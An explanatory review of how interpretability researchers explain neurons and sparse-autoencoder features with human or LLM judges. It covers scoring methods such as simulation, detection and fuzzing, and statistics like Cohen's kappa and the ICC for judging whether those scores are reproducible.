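# Reproducibility of interpretability scores for neurons and learned features, from human and LLM judges

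## What is being scored, and when is a score reproducible?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. In much of this research, a person, or more often a language model, looks at the inputs that make one part respond and writes a short description of what they have in common. Large networks have far too many parts for people to check each description, so researchers score the descriptions for accuracy, and a language model can help compute these scores for thousands of descriptions at a time. A score is reproducible if measuring it again gives about the same result, so reproducibility depends heavily on what counts as measuring again.

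### Neurons, features and explanations

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron in the model computes one number, its activation, for each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) studied the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found one that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop".

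An explanation is a short text that says which inputs activate a neuron. Here a good one might be "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the aim as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the neuron's activation. That function has low values as well as high ones, so an explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed both errors in 2024 with a similar example, in which "won't" replaces "can't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers bus stops, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

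Few neurons are this tidy. Most respond to several quite different kinds of text, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recount, and for that reason much of the field has moved on to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the internal activations of the subject model, the network under study, as a combination of a few active features out of a great many. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, the SAE takes the vector x of activations at one token and computes

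z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b_pre to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is one feature (some papers call it a latent), and its value is the feature's activation on that token. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, for GPT-4, had 16 million features. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues explained, fewer than 60 features were active at once.

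A neuron and a feature both give one activation per token, so the same scoring methods work for both, and the "stop" example applies to either. However, Gao and colleagues warn that as SAEs grow, their features become rarer and more specific, and overly broad explanations become a more serious problem.

### From the network to the number

To produce a score, researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record where the feature activates. They then take a random sample, called a draw, of the passages where it activates. An explainer, which can be a person or a language model, reads these passages and writes an explanation of the feature. A scorer, called an LLM judge if it is a large language model, uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in new passages. A formula then compares these predictions with the recorded activations. The scorer's task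 depends on the method. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation on every token. In detection, it judges whether whole passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens do.

The score depends on the feature, the explainer and the scorer. A low score can mean that the explainer missed a clear pattern, that the feature has no pattern simple enough to describe in a sentence, or that the scorer misread a good explanation. A reader can't tell which of these happened from the score alone.

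Researchers nonetheless treat the score as a fact about the feature, and often about the network. In the 2023 work, GPT-4 explained and scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI's own summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Paulo and colleagues list three uses for scores: discarding bad explanations, tuning the explainer, and identifying an SAE that is poor overall by averaging over many features. Papers that propose a new SAE design compare its average score with that of older designs. Other papers use a judge's verdicts to pick features. For instance, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a filtering prompt for a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how specific and focused a feature's explanation is, and to check the explanation against each example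 passage.

Picking individual features requires a more reproducible score than comparing averages does. The mean over hundreds of features can stay stable while individual scores change enough to reorder the features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in their tests. Anyone who studies the ten highest-scoring features needs those ten to stay near the top when the features are scored again.

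### Four ways to measure again

The simplest way to check reproducibility is to give the same judge the same explanation and passages twice. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, calls this an intra-observer or repeatability study, in which only the time of the assessment differs. The scores can still differ because a person may change her mind about a borderline passage, and a language model that samples its answers can respond differently to an identical prompt.

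If the judge changes and the materials stay the same, the study becomes an inter-observer or reproducibility study. Judges have their own habits, which can lower agreement. In an invented example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings on average, and on 88% when the fifth is excluded.

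Scores also vary with the passages sampled, even when the feature, judge and instructions stay the same. A feature may activate on thousands of passages, and a study samples only a small number. For the "stop" feature, one sample might contain almost only cases of "don't stop" and lead the explainer to the narrow explanation, while another might include enough cases of "can't stop" to prevent that mistake.

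Another laboratory tends to change the corpus, the number of passages, the explainer, the prompts, the judge and sometimes the formula all at once. To see which of these matter, van der Ben and colleagues separately varied the corpus, the passages drawn, the explainer and the phrasing of the explanation. They used one scorer throughout, so their results don't show the effect of changing the judge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) starts from the general principle that, before inferring anything about a mechanism, researchers should ask how much of the interpretation depends on how they measured it.

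A score can change without being wrong. If a feature responds to programming code, its score on code should differ from its score on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues make this allowance for changes of corpus, but not for changes in the sample drawn, the explainer or the phrasing, which are arbitrary choices and should not affect which features look interpretable. They also found poor stability between two collections of general web text, so differences in subject matter don't fully account for the instability across corpora.

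### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable to the extent that repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and valid to the extent that it measures what people take it to measure. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies the methods of psychological testing to AI systems, gives the example that a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, should not merely measure politeness. If a model's politeness were very stable from week to week, a test that measured only politeness would be highly reliable but would not be a valid test of sycophancy.

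The "stop" feature shows how an interpretability score can be reproducible even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose a judge receives 20 passages that activate the feature and 20 random passages from the web, and none of the random ones contains the word "stop". Given the too-broad explanation, which mentions only the word "stop", a careful judge sorts all 40 passages correctly. A second judge gets the same perfect score, and so does the first judge on a new sample of passages. The correct explanation would also score 40 out of 40. Passages about bus stops would distinguish the two explanations, but random text seldom includes them.

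Gao and colleagues report a similar real case, in which an explanation covering every instance of "stop" earned a high score under the method of Bills and colleagues. They attribute this to the score depending too heavily on recall (the share of truly activating text that an explanation covers) and too little on precision (the share of the text it covers that truly activates the feature). More judges and more draws of the same kind would have confirmed the high score.

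A score can easily be reliable without being valid. An unreliable score is much less likely to be valid, because a score that changes with every draw can't be measuring anything stable about the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity, and they test only reliability.

### Agreement between yes-or-no verdicts

When two judges mark each passage as activating or not, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of passages on which they give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges who answer at random also agree some of the time, and they agree very often if both nearly always answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

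κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge said "yes" at their observed rate but chose which items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two judges read the same 100 passages and each marks 10 as activating, with 5 in common. They agree on these 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.90. By chance they would both say "yes" on 0.1 × 0.1 of the passages and both say "no" on 0.9 × 0.9, so p_e is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Although the judges agree on 90% of the passages, when one marks a passage as activating, the other does so only half the time.

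The same 90% can go with very different kappas:

| Passages each judge marks, out of 100 | Passages both mark | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the bottom row, the judges share no positive verdicts. Real data can be almost as extreme. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study from psychiatric care, reports one item on which eight raters reached 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of only 0.027. Nearly all the answers were the same, so the agreement expected by chance was almost as high as the agreement observed.

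SAE features are prone to this problem because they are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a feature. On unselected text, two judges could agree on almost every passage just by answering "no", so experimenters build a mix with plenty of activating passages. EleutherAI's detection tests used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature. The chosen mix affects kappa, so kappas from studies with different mixes are hard to compare. Positive agreement is a useful figure to report alongside kappa. It is the number of passages both judges mark divided by the average number each marks, which is 5 out of 10 in the worked example.

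### Agreement between numerical scores

Most interpretability scores are numbers on a scale. The table below gives invented scores for two sets of three features, each scored in two runs. The two runs differ by exactly 0.10 for every feature, so the measurement is equally noisy in both sets.

| Feature | Spread-out set, run 1 | Spread-out set, run 2 | Similar set, run 1 | Similar set, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
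| A | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Rank correlation measures how closely two runs agree on the order of the features. When there are no ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The spread-out features keep their order, so their rank correlation is 1. In the similar set, the order changes from B, A, C to A, C, B, and the rank correlation is −0.5. Since only order counts, two judges would still have a rank correlation of 1 if one scored every feature 0.3 lower than the other.

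The intraclass correlation (ICC) works with the scores themselves. It is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The variance within features is the noise, which is 0.005 in both sets (two values 0.10 apart have a variance of 0.1² / 2). The variance between features is the variance of the features' average scores minus half the noise, because averaging two runs leaves half of it. In the spread-out set this gives 0.09 − 0.0025 = 0.0875, and an ICC of 0.0875 / 0.0925, or about 0.95. In the similar set it gives 0.0025 − 0.0025 = 0, and an ICC of 0. The judge was equally noisy in both sets, but the features in the similar set differed too little for the measurement to tell them apart. With real data the subtraction can give a negative number, which is why some published ICCs are slightly negative.

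A low ICC can therefore result from noisy measurement or from features that differ little from one another, and a reader needs the variances to tell which. Vanbelle and colleagues make the same point about patients, and note that kappa is also sensitive to how much the subjects vary. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and anything below 0.50 poor. These cutoffs are conventions, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, argue that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use.

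Whether a judge's consistent strictness matters also depends on how the scores will be used. In a simulation by Liljequist and colleagues, true scores have a standard deviation of 10 and noise has one of 5, so the ICC is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. If the judges also differ in strictness, with a standard deviation of 5, the consistency ICC excludes this variance and stays at 0.80, while the absolute-agreement ICC includes it and falls to 100 / (100 + 25 + 25), or 0.67. The consistency ICC is enough for choosing features within one study, since the same judge scores every feature, but comparing scores from different papers requires the absolute-agreement ICC.

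Reliability also sets an upper limit on validity, which can be calculated from the ICC. In classical test theory, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, reliability is the squared correlation between the observed score and the true score, meaning the score without measurement error. An ICC of 0.25 therefore implies a correlation of only 0.5 between features' observed and true scores. As long as the errors are random, the observed scores can't correlate more strongly than 0.5 with anything else, including whatever a researcher means by "interpretable".

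These measures can give conflicting results on the same ratings. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had evaluators rate interpretability output on five-point scales for qualities such as comprehensibility and usefulness. Their ratings rarely differed by more than one point, yet for one of the two systems tested, the ICCs of single ratings were only about 0.1 or lower. The paper attributes the low ICCs to raters with different levels of expertise using the scale differently, and treats the closeness of the ratings as strong practical agreement. This interpretation is too generous, because if most ratings are 3 or 4, raters will be within a point of each other regardless of what they are rating. And if raters differed mainly in strictness, they should still have agreed on which qualities scored highest, but Kendall's W, a measure of shared ranking that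 runs from 0 to 1, was 0.260 for one system and 0.083 for the other.

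## How are explanations of neurons and features produced?

Methods for producing explanations differ in their inputs, the form an explanation can take, and how many decisions they leave to the researcher. The first automated methods were for networks that process images.

### Neurons in image networks

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) picks each neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. It needs images whose regions already have labels such as "grass" or "dog". For each neuron, it marks the regions where the activation exceeds a high threshold, then finds the concept whose labelled regions overlap most with the marked ones. One measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron's marked regions cover 100 pixels, "grass" covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the index is 50 / (100 + 150 − 50), or 0.25.

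No step here involves chance, so the same images, list and threshold give the same label every time. But the researcher chooses all three, and a neuron that responds to something missing from the list can't get the right label. Compositional Explanations, a 2020 method by Mu and Andreas, can join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", but it still needs the list.

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, wanted to describe neurons like one that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. Their system, MILAN, writes free text. It represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train it, they collected such sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and had three people describe what each set had in common. One model learned from these descriptions to estimate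 p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the images E with the words d. Another learned p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. MILAN generates candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "patterns" has a probability of 0.10 both for these images and for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.06 for these images and 0.0001 in general. With λ at 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues used, "patterns" scores −1.84 and "grass near animals" scores −0.97, so MILAN picks the specific description even though it is less probable for these images. Setting λ to 0 would give ordinary captioning, while setting it to 1 penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions stop being fluent.

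Hernandez and colleagues compared the methods on four networks and found that MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than those from plain captioning or Network Dissection. MILAN still made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and it sometimes described the surroundings of the marked region instead of the region itself.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) labels neurons without needing labelled regions or annotators. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to rate how well each word on a list fits each image. The word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations becomes the label. A researcher can easily change the word list, but the label also depends on how CLIP connects words with images.

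All these methods focus on a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect these activations account for. They switched off an image classifier's neurons one at a time and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that MILAN uses accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses accounted for 1.5%. The effect on these images was about eight times the average per image, but there were too few of them to account for much of the total.

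An explanation based on a neuron's top images may not hold for the rest. Oikarinen and Weng found that images with weaker activations are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them. They instead explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet". They estimate how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using existing labels or a model similar to CLIP. They then add concepts one at a time to predict the neuron's activations on all the images, stopping at ten or when another concept improves the prediction too little. The researcher chooses this minimum improvement, which affects how long the explanation gets.

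### Neurons and features in language models

The procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 uses no list of concepts and needs no human descriptions for training. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's code, describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). The researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, the subject model. For each neuron, they take the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 gets these excerpts with one token per line, followed by a tab and the token's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. For the "stop" neuron, the line for "stop" might end in 10 and most other lines in 0. After seeing a few worked examples in the same format, GPT-4 writes a short description of the new neuron.

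Published accounts disagree even about this well-known procedure. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the researchers ran 50,000 examples and used the top 20. The figures from Lee and colleagues are more likely to be right because they worked with the code. Someone who followed the class notes would show GPT-4 four times as many passages as Lee and colleagues report.

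OpenAI also had GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples, then rewrote the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. This raised the scores, although GPT-4's explanations remained worse than those written by people.

Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text, and this choice of text affected which features they could explain. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 30% activated 200 times or fewer and 15% never activated. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%.

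Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 passages of 32 tokens. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and the activation values follow each passage. The explainer's instructions are to write a concise description and not to list several possible interpretations, and it may leave out uninformative examples. These instructions keep explanations short, but they probably also make the explainer more likely to give a single description when a feature responds to two unrelated things.

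Shorter prompts and cheaper models made it affordable to explain millions of features. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. The cheaper explanations were not obviously worse. On a sample of 100 features, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written by humans and by Llama had almost the same median fuzzing and detection scores.

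### What the explainer reads

A third group made different choices again. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, produced descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They work at Transluce, an interpretability research organisation. The three procedures compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Paulo and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
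|---|---|---|---|
| Source of passages | Subject model's training data | Web text | Web text and chatbot conversations |
| Passages shown | 5 | 40 | 10 to 20 |
| Activation levels | Highest only | Spread across levels | Highest only |
| Tokens per passage | 64 | 32 | Up to 95 |
| How active tokens appear | Activation beside every token | Brackets, with values listed afterwards | Brackets only |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini, later fine-tuned |

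An explanation's meaning can depend on the activation levels of the passages shown to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, that was explained in two ways. Given only the top passages, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, as in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. Given passages from the whole range of activations, it described words for separation in space or time, such as "buffers", "zones" or "cushions", along with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the name of a television show. The first explanation is easier to understand but leaves out much of the text that activates the feature. Its detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the second.

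Sampling passages from a wider range doesn't always help. Another feature's top passages were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the explainer identified this. When given passages from the whole range, it produced a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. The detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54, just above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

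These large differences barely show in the median detection score, which across more than 500 features was 0.72 for explanations written from top passages and 0.74 for those written from passages at a spread of activation levels. Paulo and colleagues also scored the explanations on passages from every level of activation, which penalises narrow explanations. They point out that scoring only on the top passages would have hidden this narrowness. Choi and colleagues used only the top passages because earlier researchers had found them informative, but acknowledged that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations.

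Beyond a certain number, additional passages seem to matter less. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 passages to 0.76 with 40, and was 0.75 with 60. Removing the activation values from the prompt lowered the median score only from 0.76 to 0.75. Passage length also limits the kinds of pattern an explainer can find. Paulo and colleagues expect to miss features that depend on longer text because their passages were 32 tokens long.

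Marking the active tokens differently can also change the explanation. For one neuron on Lee and colleagues' project page, GPT-3.5 gave the explanation "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" with the original format, which puts one token and its activation on each line. With a plain list of the most active tokens, its explanation was prepositions, specifically "to". The original format also makes the text hard to read and took 2,338 tokens per prompt, compared with 886 when Lee and colleagues put square brackets around the active words in ordinary text.

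### What a feature does to the model's output

The methods above describe the inputs that activate a feature but not what the feature does afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model more likely to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. "Activates on full stops" would describe the neuron's input perfectly in both cases.

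Paulo and colleagues therefore also tried explaining features by their effect on the output. They take ten passages and cut each one off at the first token where the feature activates. They then amplify the feature at that point, record which next tokens become more likely, and have a language model summarise the pattern. In an example from their prompt, amplifying a neuron after "Given 4x is less than 10," raises the probability of "4" by 0.11 and of "10" by 0.04. This result and those from two other passages lead to the explanation "numbers". Another method needs less computation and no passages. It uses the feature's output weights to calculate which tokens the feature promotes.

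A feature's effects on the model's output can be simple to explain even when the inputs that activate it are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain by their effects. A low score may therefore mean that the researcher described the feature's inputs when its effects would have been easier to explain. Inputs and effects can also differ in subject. One feature activates on phrases about bidding but makes words about war more likely.

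The researcher has to decide how strongly to amplify the feature. If the amplification is very strong, the model may give the same output for every passage, which is easy to explain but is little evidence of what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at matched strengths, adjusting the amplification until the model's next-token probabilities differ from their normal values by a set amount.

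### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, can check its guesses by running experiments, unlike an explainer that only reads a fixed set of passages. Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built it in 2024 to study vision models. Atkinson and Feucht explain that MAIA starts with a question, such as which images activate a particular neuron, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, writes programs to investigate it. These programs can find the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images, and ask another copy of GPT-4V to describe them. GPT-4V logs the results and uses them to choose the next experiment.

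If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, MAIA can remove the grass or replace the dog with a cat, and measure the activation again. A method that works from existing images can tell whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass only if the collection contains dogs indoors and grass without dogs. The developers also tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose correct explanations they knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people with the same tools.

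The researcher still chooses the tools, the opening question and the underlying model, but no longer chooses every input, which makes the procedure harder to repeat exactly. If GPT-4V starts by removing the grass in one run and by changing the dog in another, the later experiments and the final explanation may also differ.

### Explainers trained on scores

Another approach is to generate several explanations and keep the one that scores best. For each neuron in a sample of 2,000, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates, varying the passages and the worked example in the prompt. A second model scored each candidate by simulation. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the highest-scoring explanations directly. For the final database, they still generated 25 candidates per neuron and kept the best.

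Candidate explanations of the same neuron can vary widely. Choi and colleagues show five for a neuron in layer 31, with scores of 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring one lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while another describes mentions of stability and reliability. A researcher who generated only one explanation could easily have concluded that the neuron has no clear meaning.

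The automated descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those by human annotators. This is weak evidence that the automated descriptions are better, because Choi and colleagues selected them using that kind of score but did not select the human ones this way. The simulating model was also trained on explanations by the same explainer. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to explain and simulate, since an explanation can score well if both models make the same mistake about a concept. Choi and colleagues did use different models, but training one on the other's output may bring back some of this problem.

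He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained an explainer that needs no example passages when it writes an explanation. It receives the feature's own vector v, the direction that the feature adds to the subject model's internal activations. The prompt contains a placeholder word, and the researchers change the explainer's activation vector h at that word, near the start of its network, to

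h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

The fraction scales the feature's vector to the same length as h. The explainer first learns to explain such vectors by imitating explanations from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. It then writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of these texts in the subject model. Training shifts the explainer toward higher-scoring explanations, and a second round repeats this with the improved explainer.

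These scores come from the network itself, so a fluent but false explanation usually does badly. In one example from He and colleagues, Neuronpedia's explanation for a feature was general web development, and a text based on it didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's explanation was the programming language Dart, and a text based on that activated the feature more strongly than any passage in Neuronpedia's records.

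However, the score does little to discourage narrow explanations. For the "stop" feature, the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would produce texts that activate the feature strongly, and the score would not show that "can't stop" was missing. He and colleagues acknowledge a related trade-off. When they increased the number of candidates from two to ten, the explanations became better at producing activating texts but worse at describing the feature's effect on the output.

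He and colleagues also repeated the training with four random seeds, which changed the features used for training, and tested each explainer on the same 100 new features. Across the four explainers, between 39.8% and 41.9% of generated texts activated the feature strongly. The average is therefore quite reproducible, but they don't report whether the explainers gave similar explanations of the same feature.

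Finally, three annotators each judged 50 features. For each one, they read an explanation and chose which of two texts activated the feature. The wrong text was similar in meaning to the right one but had an activation of zero, which makes this test harder than one with random text. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. The annotators averaged 43.67 with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.67 with Claude's, 37.33 with GPT's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default ones.

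The lead over Neuronpedia is large, but the three-point lead over Claude could be due to chance. If the 50 features are independent, one annotator's score of about 44 has a standard error of about 2.4. Averaging over three annotators reduces this error, but only slightly if they all tend to fail on the same features. He et al. report only the averages, with no measure of agreement between the annotators.

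## How does a scorer turn an explanation into a number?

Most scoring methods test how well a scorer can use the explanation to predict where the feature is active. They differ in what the scorer predicts and in the formula that turns its answers into a score, so 0.7 is an excellent score under one method, but a scorer can reach it under another without reading the explanation.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, together with their procedure for writing explanations. The scorer, which they call the simulator, reads the explanation and a passage, and predicts the activation on every token as a number from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the recorded activations a and the predictions p, whose averages are ā and p̄:

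r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

For example, if each word is one token, the recorded activations on "Please don't stop the music" might be 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, while the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. The numerator is 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60, and the two sums of squares are 48 and 80, so r is 60 / √3840, or about 0.97. The simulator missed the weak activation on "music", but this lowered the correlation only slightly. If it had predicted 10 for "don't" instead of "stop", the correlation would have been −0.32.

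Correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their size. A simulator that predicted 5 for "stop" instead of 10 would also get 0.97. One that predicted 0 for every word would get no score because the formula would divide by zero, so the researcher would have to decide how to count that case.

To score a neuron's explanation, OpenAI pooled the tokens from all of the neuron's test passages into one list and computed a single correlation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) confirmed this by recomputing the published scores of 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions. Pooling gives the simulator credit for picking out the right passages, even if it can't find the right tokens in them. Suppose a second passage of five words never activates the feature. A simulator that predicts 5 for every word of "Please don't stop the music" and 0 for every word of the second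 passage gets a pooled correlation of 0.42, although its predictions don't vary within either passage.

The choice of correlation can also change which simulator looks better. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compared GPT-4 with another simulator, Jev, on the same 400 neurons and explanations. Jev's pooled correlation was 0.037 higher, but GPT-4 had the higher average rank correlation (0.083 against 0.074), a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

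Researchers must also choose the test passages, and random ones often don't activate the feature at all. If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, scattered independently through the text, a test set of 20 random passages of 64 tokens has an 88% chance of containing no active token. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If neither appears in the test set, the set can't show whether an explanation is right. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which test the simulator on a mix of random passages and passages that activate the neuron most. Paulo and colleagues point out that this biases the score towards the top passages, and that researchers accept the bias because the method reduces noise and takes little compute.

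Correlation is a substitute for a more direct test. In ablation scoring, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the researchers run the subject model with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from normal. They then repeat this with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is

1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

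If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.02 and the average activation shifts it by 0.10, the score is 0.80. An explanation that does no better than the average activation scores 0. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

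Even with correlation, simulation takes a lot of computation because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one feature on 100 passages takes 497,000 tokens of input and 47,000 of output if the scorer writes out each prediction in turn. A faster version puts the whole passage in the prompt with a slot for each activation, and the researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible numbers in each slot. This takes 105,000 tokens of input and 5 of output, but the providers of the leading commercial models did not make the necessary probabilities available when Paulo and colleagues wrote.

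Later papers have used the name "simulation" for other tasks. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulation score as a correlation of token-level predictions, but under the prompt they print, the scorer returns a single number from 0 to 10 for each text and doesn't have to locate the active token.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the 0-to-10 predictions with yes-or-no judgments. They reasoned that an SAE feature is zero on almost all text, so whether it is active accounts for most of the variation in its activation.

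In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five passages of about 32 tokens each, in shuffled order, and returns a list such as [1, 0, 0, 0, 1], where 1 means the passage fits the explanation. The full test has 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct verdicts.

The prompt also includes a few worked examples for the judge to learn from, but they are inconsistent about how strict to be. One example uses the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Its answer key counts a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end. Under the detection instructions, the judge should also return 1 if "the sentence is correctly labeled", which makes sense for fuzzing but not for detection, where the passages have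 no labels.

In fuzzing, double angle brackets mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In the version EleutherAI published in July 2024, all 70 test passages activate the feature. In 50 of them the marks are on the active tokens, and in the other 20 they are on randomly chosen inactive ones. Each incorrectly marked passage has as many marks as the correctly marked passages have on average, so the judge can't identify it by counting marks.

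Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores. Suppose a judge receives the explanation "verbs" for the "stop" feature. For detection, it reads ten activating passages and ten others. Nearly every 32-token passage contains a verb, so it answers "yes" to all 20 and scores 0.50, the same as guessing. For fuzzing, it reads ten passages with "stop" marked and ten with a random word marked. It accepts "stop" every time because "stop" is a verb. It rejects eight of the random words, such as "the" and "music", and accepts the two that are verbs. It is right 18 times out of 20 and scores 0.90.

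Paulo and colleagues found a real feature much like this in Gemma 2 9B. Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 by fuzzing and 0.43 by detection. The judge recognised marked words such as "is" as the right kind of word, but it couldn't tell from the explanation alone which passages would activate the feature, because "is" also appears in a lot of text that doesn't activate it.

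The opposite can happen when an explanation gives the right topic but not the right tokens. If a feature activates on the commas in recipes, a judge given the explanation "recipes" may sort whole passages almost perfectly. In fuzzing, the judge would probably reject a marked comma and accept a marked "butter", both incorrectly.

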